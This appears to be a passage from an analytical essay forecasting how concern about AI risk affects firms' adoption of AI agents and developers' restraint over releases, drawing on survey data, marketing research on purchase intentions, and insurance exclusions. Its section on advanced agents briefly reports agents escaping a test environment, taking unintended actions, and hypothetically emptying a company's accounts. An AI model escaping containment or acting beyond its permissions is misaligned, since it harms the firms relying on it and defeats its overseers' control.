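Even a large rise in concern may not change adoption much. If the share of worried firms in the example rose from 60% to 80%, and worry had the same effect on each firm as before, total adoption would be 42% instead of 44%, a delay of about five weeks.

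The formula can also turn official figures on AI into upper limits. If every American firm that named privacy or security as a reason for staying out had adopted AI, use would have been 30% instead of 18%. At the pace of growth between January and July 2026, that gap is worth about sixteen months. For the EU, where the figures are 20% and 26%, growth since 2023 gives about eight months. The true delays are probably much shorter, since many of these firms had other reasons too. (The European limit leaves out firms that never considered AI.)

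### When one release is enough

An average across firms works well when each firm's decision adds a little to the total, as when companies give agents access to their billing systems. It can be badly misleading when a single release is enough to cause the harm, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy.

Suppose ten developers could each release such a model, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. There is therefore about a 65% chance that at least one developer will release it, even though nine of the ten hold back on average. For a 90% chance that nobody releases it, each developer would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.99.

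Developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research, face some of the same laws and watch each other. The table gives the chance, under different assumptions, that all ten hold back.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten hold back |
|---|---|
| Each holds back with probability 0.9, independently | 35% |
| Shared fear half of the time | 55% |
| All ten always make the same choice | 90% |
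| A shared rule raises each probability to 0.99 | 90% |
| Fear of losing to a rival lowers each probability to 0.8 | 11% |

In the second row, there is an even chance that an alarming test result convinces all ten developers to hold back. Otherwise, each holds back with probability 0.8. Any one developer still holds back 90% of the time, as in the first row, so a forecaster could not distinguish the two situations by surveying developers.

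Shared fears also have a drawback. If all ten developers rely on the same safety test and it misses a danger, they may all release the model. A rule that applies whether or not a developer is afraid avoids this problem, but it works only on developers it can reach.

Developers will also judge the danger differently, and the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. A forecaster should therefore focus less on the average developer's concern and more on the least worried developer able to build the system. The number of developers able to build it also matters, and tends to grow as costs fall. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that all hold back is 35% with ten developers and 12% with twenty.

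### How well stated intentions have predicted sales

Marketing researchers have spent decades comparing what people say they will buy with what they buy. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a 1989 study by Linda Jamieson and Frank Bass, which found that 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients regularly used purchase intentions. Jamieson and Bass also described the rules of thumb that practitioners used to convert intentions into sales. For example, a practitioner might count 80% of the people who say they will "definitely" buy and 30% of those who say "probably" as buyers.

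Intentions are useful if a forecaster corrects them in this way. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) tested four ways of forecasting from intentions against a simple extension of past sales. Three of its data sets covered car purchases in France and the United States, and one covered American wireless phone subscriptions. All four methods were more accurate than extending past sales in every set, and averaging the four reduced errors by about a third. But an earlier study of cars and houses found that past sales predicted better, so the question isn't settled.

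A forecaster can correct firms' stated plans by subtracting last year's error. If 40% of firms said last year that they would deploy an agent and 25% did, the answers were 15 points too high. If 50% say so this year, 35% is a reasonable forecast. This requires asking the same question every year and checking what happened, which few surveys on AI agents do.

A larger sample doesn't help without a correction. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, explain that people's errors don't cancel out because many err in the same direction. People often exaggerate their demand for new high-tech products, for example. Their circumstances also change after the survey, and some never get around to buying. Being asked can make people more likely to buy, especially if they have little experience with the product.

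Stated intentions are a weaker guide to purchases of new products than of familiar ones. In 2004, Alexander (2008, *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*) asked people which of a list of entertainment and communication products they meant to acquire within six months, and four months later asked 620 of them what they had bought. He scored each product's newness by how unsure people were of its benefits and how much they would have to change their habits. A statistical model estimated that 28% to 37% of people who planned to get a flat-screen TV, among the least new products, had done so, compared with 13% to 19% for blogging services, the newest, and the difference grew with time.

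AI agents would probably score high on newness, since firms are unsure what agents will do for them and have to reorganise work to use them. A forecaster should therefore discount plans to deploy agents more than plans to buy laptops. The size of that discount is uncertain. When Alexander treated each product as one observation, the effect of newness on follow-through was clear only after he accounted for price and how many people already owned the product.

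In the 2007 version of *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (1997), Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for specific brands than for whole categories. American firms' plans for AI use are consistent with the finding about short periods, since on average they came within two points of actual use six months later.

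Armstrong and colleagues add that the person answering should be the one who decides, should have a plan and be able to carry it out, and should be unlikely to learn anything that would change it. Security staff surveyed about their company's agents often aren't the ones who decide how those agents are used. An AI developer's plans for next year don't meet the last condition, because a rival's launch can change them overnight.

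People who don't plan to buy a product seldom do, but they can still account for most of its sales. Suppose 10 people in 100 plan to buy a product and five of them do, while nine of the other 90 also buy it. Nine of the 14 buyers hadn't planned to. Similarly, most firms that say they won't use agents next year may not use them, but the few that do could still make up most of the new users.

All these studies asked people what they would do. Concern is less directly tied to behaviour than intention is, so a forecaster who can choose the question should ask for the probability of the decision itself. Armstrong and colleagues cite several studies in which an eleven-point scale of purchase probability predicted better than other intention questions. One reason is that people can give some chance to a purchase they haven't planned. A useful question for a manager would be "What is the chance that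 your company will let an AI agent send payments without human approval by next December?"

If a forecaster has both a trend and a set of corrected intentions, averaging the two is a sensible default. Armstrong and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong case for unequal ones.

### What recent AI forecasts missed

Forecasters can misjudge the trend itself, as most people did over the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as was the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to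 18 months.

Todd himself was too cautious. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Using log-odds in the delay formula helps to avoid the second mistake.

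Forecasts of how much people would use AI missed by less than forecasts of what AI could do. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Measured in log-odds, Todd's error on FrontierMath was about nine times as large, though he was also looking further ahead. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So a forecaster who now expects agents' abilities to improve faster should not raise the forecast for their use by the same amount.

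Forecasters can also overcorrect. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

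Forecasts based on concern have also been wrong because they predicted too much change. For example, early predictions of cloud suppliers' losses after Snowden's disclosures were too high.

### Which signals cost something

Some expressions of concern are stronger evidence than others because the speaker gives something up to make them, which economists call costly signalling. An executive who isn't worried can still tick "very concerned" in a survey, but is less likely to turn down a profitable contract over the same risk. The table starts with the signal that requires the least sacrifice. This order is inferred from incentives, and a forecaster should drop it if the record of past signals contradicts it.

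| Signal | What it costs the speaker | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | Almost nothing | The question prompted it |
| Public statement | Embarrassment if the speaker ignores it | Publicity, or a wish to slow rivals |
| Safety budget | Money and staff | Preparing for a bigger launch |
| Contract terms | Lost sales or a worse price | Ordinary bargaining over liability |
| Insurance exclusion | Lost premiums | Too little data to set a price |
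| Binding threshold | Control over the company's own releases | A limit too high to matter |

Spending money on a concern shows that it is real, but may not lead to restraint. A bank that hires twenty people to monitor its AI agents is clearly worried about them, but it is also about to use many of them. Budgets mostly predict mitigation. Contract terms are more informative about the scope of deployment, because a customer that forbids its supplier's agent to access payment data has limited in writing what the agent can do.

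Insurers are worth watching because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August 2026 that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Agents pose a particular problem for cyber insurers, who had spent years defining what counts as a hack and now face new questions about it, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

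But insurers don't all agree. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies don't mention AI and that the market has no clear standard. A customer with such a policy may find out whether a loss is covered only after it happens. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes even over explicit exclusions.

An exclusion also can't slow a deployment if the customer doesn't know about it. Lucas writes that most clients haven't checked their cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She has an interest in insurers wanting to price AI, but insurance customers do tend not to read their policies closely. For now, exclusions are better evidence of what insurers think than of what their customers will do.

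Insurance exclusions for AI could become a good test of whether risk slows deployment. Business policies renew in different months, so some firms will lose their AI cover in January while similar firms keep it until July. If the January group knows about the change and deploys fewer agents that spring than the July group, the loss of cover is a likely cause. Surveys of concern have lacked a comparison this close to an experiment.

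Binding thresholds belong at the top of the ranking only if someone other than the developer can enforce them. A threshold that the developer can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, should rank closer to a public statement. A forecaster should give more weight to a law, or a contract that lets an outsider stop a release, because it restricts the developer much more.

### Do advanced agents break the pattern?

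Companies mostly kept adopting the cloud and connected devices despite their worries. Advanced agents differ from both in ways that could make that history a poor guide, though not all of the differences suggest slower adoption.

AI agents can harm people who had no say in the decision to deploy them. Suppose an agent would earn a firm $50,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, mostly to strangers. The expected damage is $100,000, so the agent does more harm than good. But if the firm would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $10,000, and it deploys the agent anyway. Voluntary restraint should therefore be weaker than it was with cloud computing, where a company mainly risked its own data. But strangers can sue and vote, and harm to outsiders is a common reason for governments to act. Governments imposed the European restrictions on GM crops and the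 closure of German nuclear plants.

Some harms from agents would also be impossible to undo. Developers have more reason to wait when a mistake would be permanent, and OpenAI postponed a downloadable model for this reason in 2025. But that reason is much weaker once a rival has released something similar, because holding back then protects little.

Agents may also spread faster than earlier technologies, since a company can often add them to software it already has. Faster growth shortens any delay that worry causes. If yearly growth in log-odds doubled from 0.847 to 1.694, the gap between 50% and 40% adoption would amount to a delay of under three months instead of almost six. Faster growth also leaves less time to pass a law before most firms use agents. If work on a rule began at 10% adoption and took three years, 59% of firms would be users by the time it passed at the slower pace, and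 95% at the faster one, and many of them would oppose it.

Incidents are the best reason to expect deployment to slow. A news story about an agent that emptied a company's accounts is specific and easy to imagine, so it should stop some people who had gone ahead only because they were unsure of the harm. OpenAI reportedly paused training after its agents escaped from a test environment. But most companies in SailPoint's survey planned to deploy more agents despite unintended actions by agents. Surviving small failures may even reassure people.

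These differences are not a strong reason to abandon the trend when forecasting how many firms will use agents. They matter more for the few systems that could do severe and permanent harm. For those systems, the history of cloud computing is almost irrelevant. The conditions that helped restraint in the past are a better guide, such as few capable developers, visible breaches and an enforceable rule. A serious incident would probably slow both ordinary and dangerous uses, but it is likely to slow the most dangerous ones for longer.

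### Three questions to forecast

Forecasters can test these ideas only with questions that have a date and a clear way to settle the answer. The probabilities below are rough starting points.

*Will at least 30% of American firms report using AI in July 2027?* The answer is yes if the last round of the Census Bureau's business survey to close that month shows that 30.0% or more of firms nationally use AI in any business function. The forecast is void if the Bureau drops or rewords its AI question. The forecast covers all AI because this survey has a long enough record to give a trend. Use was 21.7% in July 2026, and would reach about 31.5% if its log-odds kept growing at the pace of the preceding six months. An extra three-month delay, from new worries or anything else, would leave it just under 29%. A yes is therefore a little more likely than not.

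*Will a leading developer hold back a finished model for at least 90 days in 2027, mainly for safety reasons?* The developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2027, one of them has publicly said that it finished training a model, named safety as the main reason for withholding it, and kept it from ordinary customers for 90 consecutive days in 2027. Giving early access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, doesn't rule out a yes. That release is the closest match since spring 2023, which suggests a chance of about one in four. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown are a reason to go somewhat higher.

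*Will an outside body be able to enforce a capability limit on all four of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI by 31 December 2027?* The answer is yes if a law in force or a signed agreement sets a numerical limit on how capable a model each company may train or release, and lets a government or another outside body fine or stop a company that exceeds it. Reporting requirements and policies that a company can change by itself don't count. If each company independently had a 50% chance of accepting such a limit, there would be about a 6% chance that all four would accept. A single law could bind all four, so most of the probability comes from government action. With a little over a year to go and President Trump opposed to regulation, 5% seems a reasonable starting estimate.
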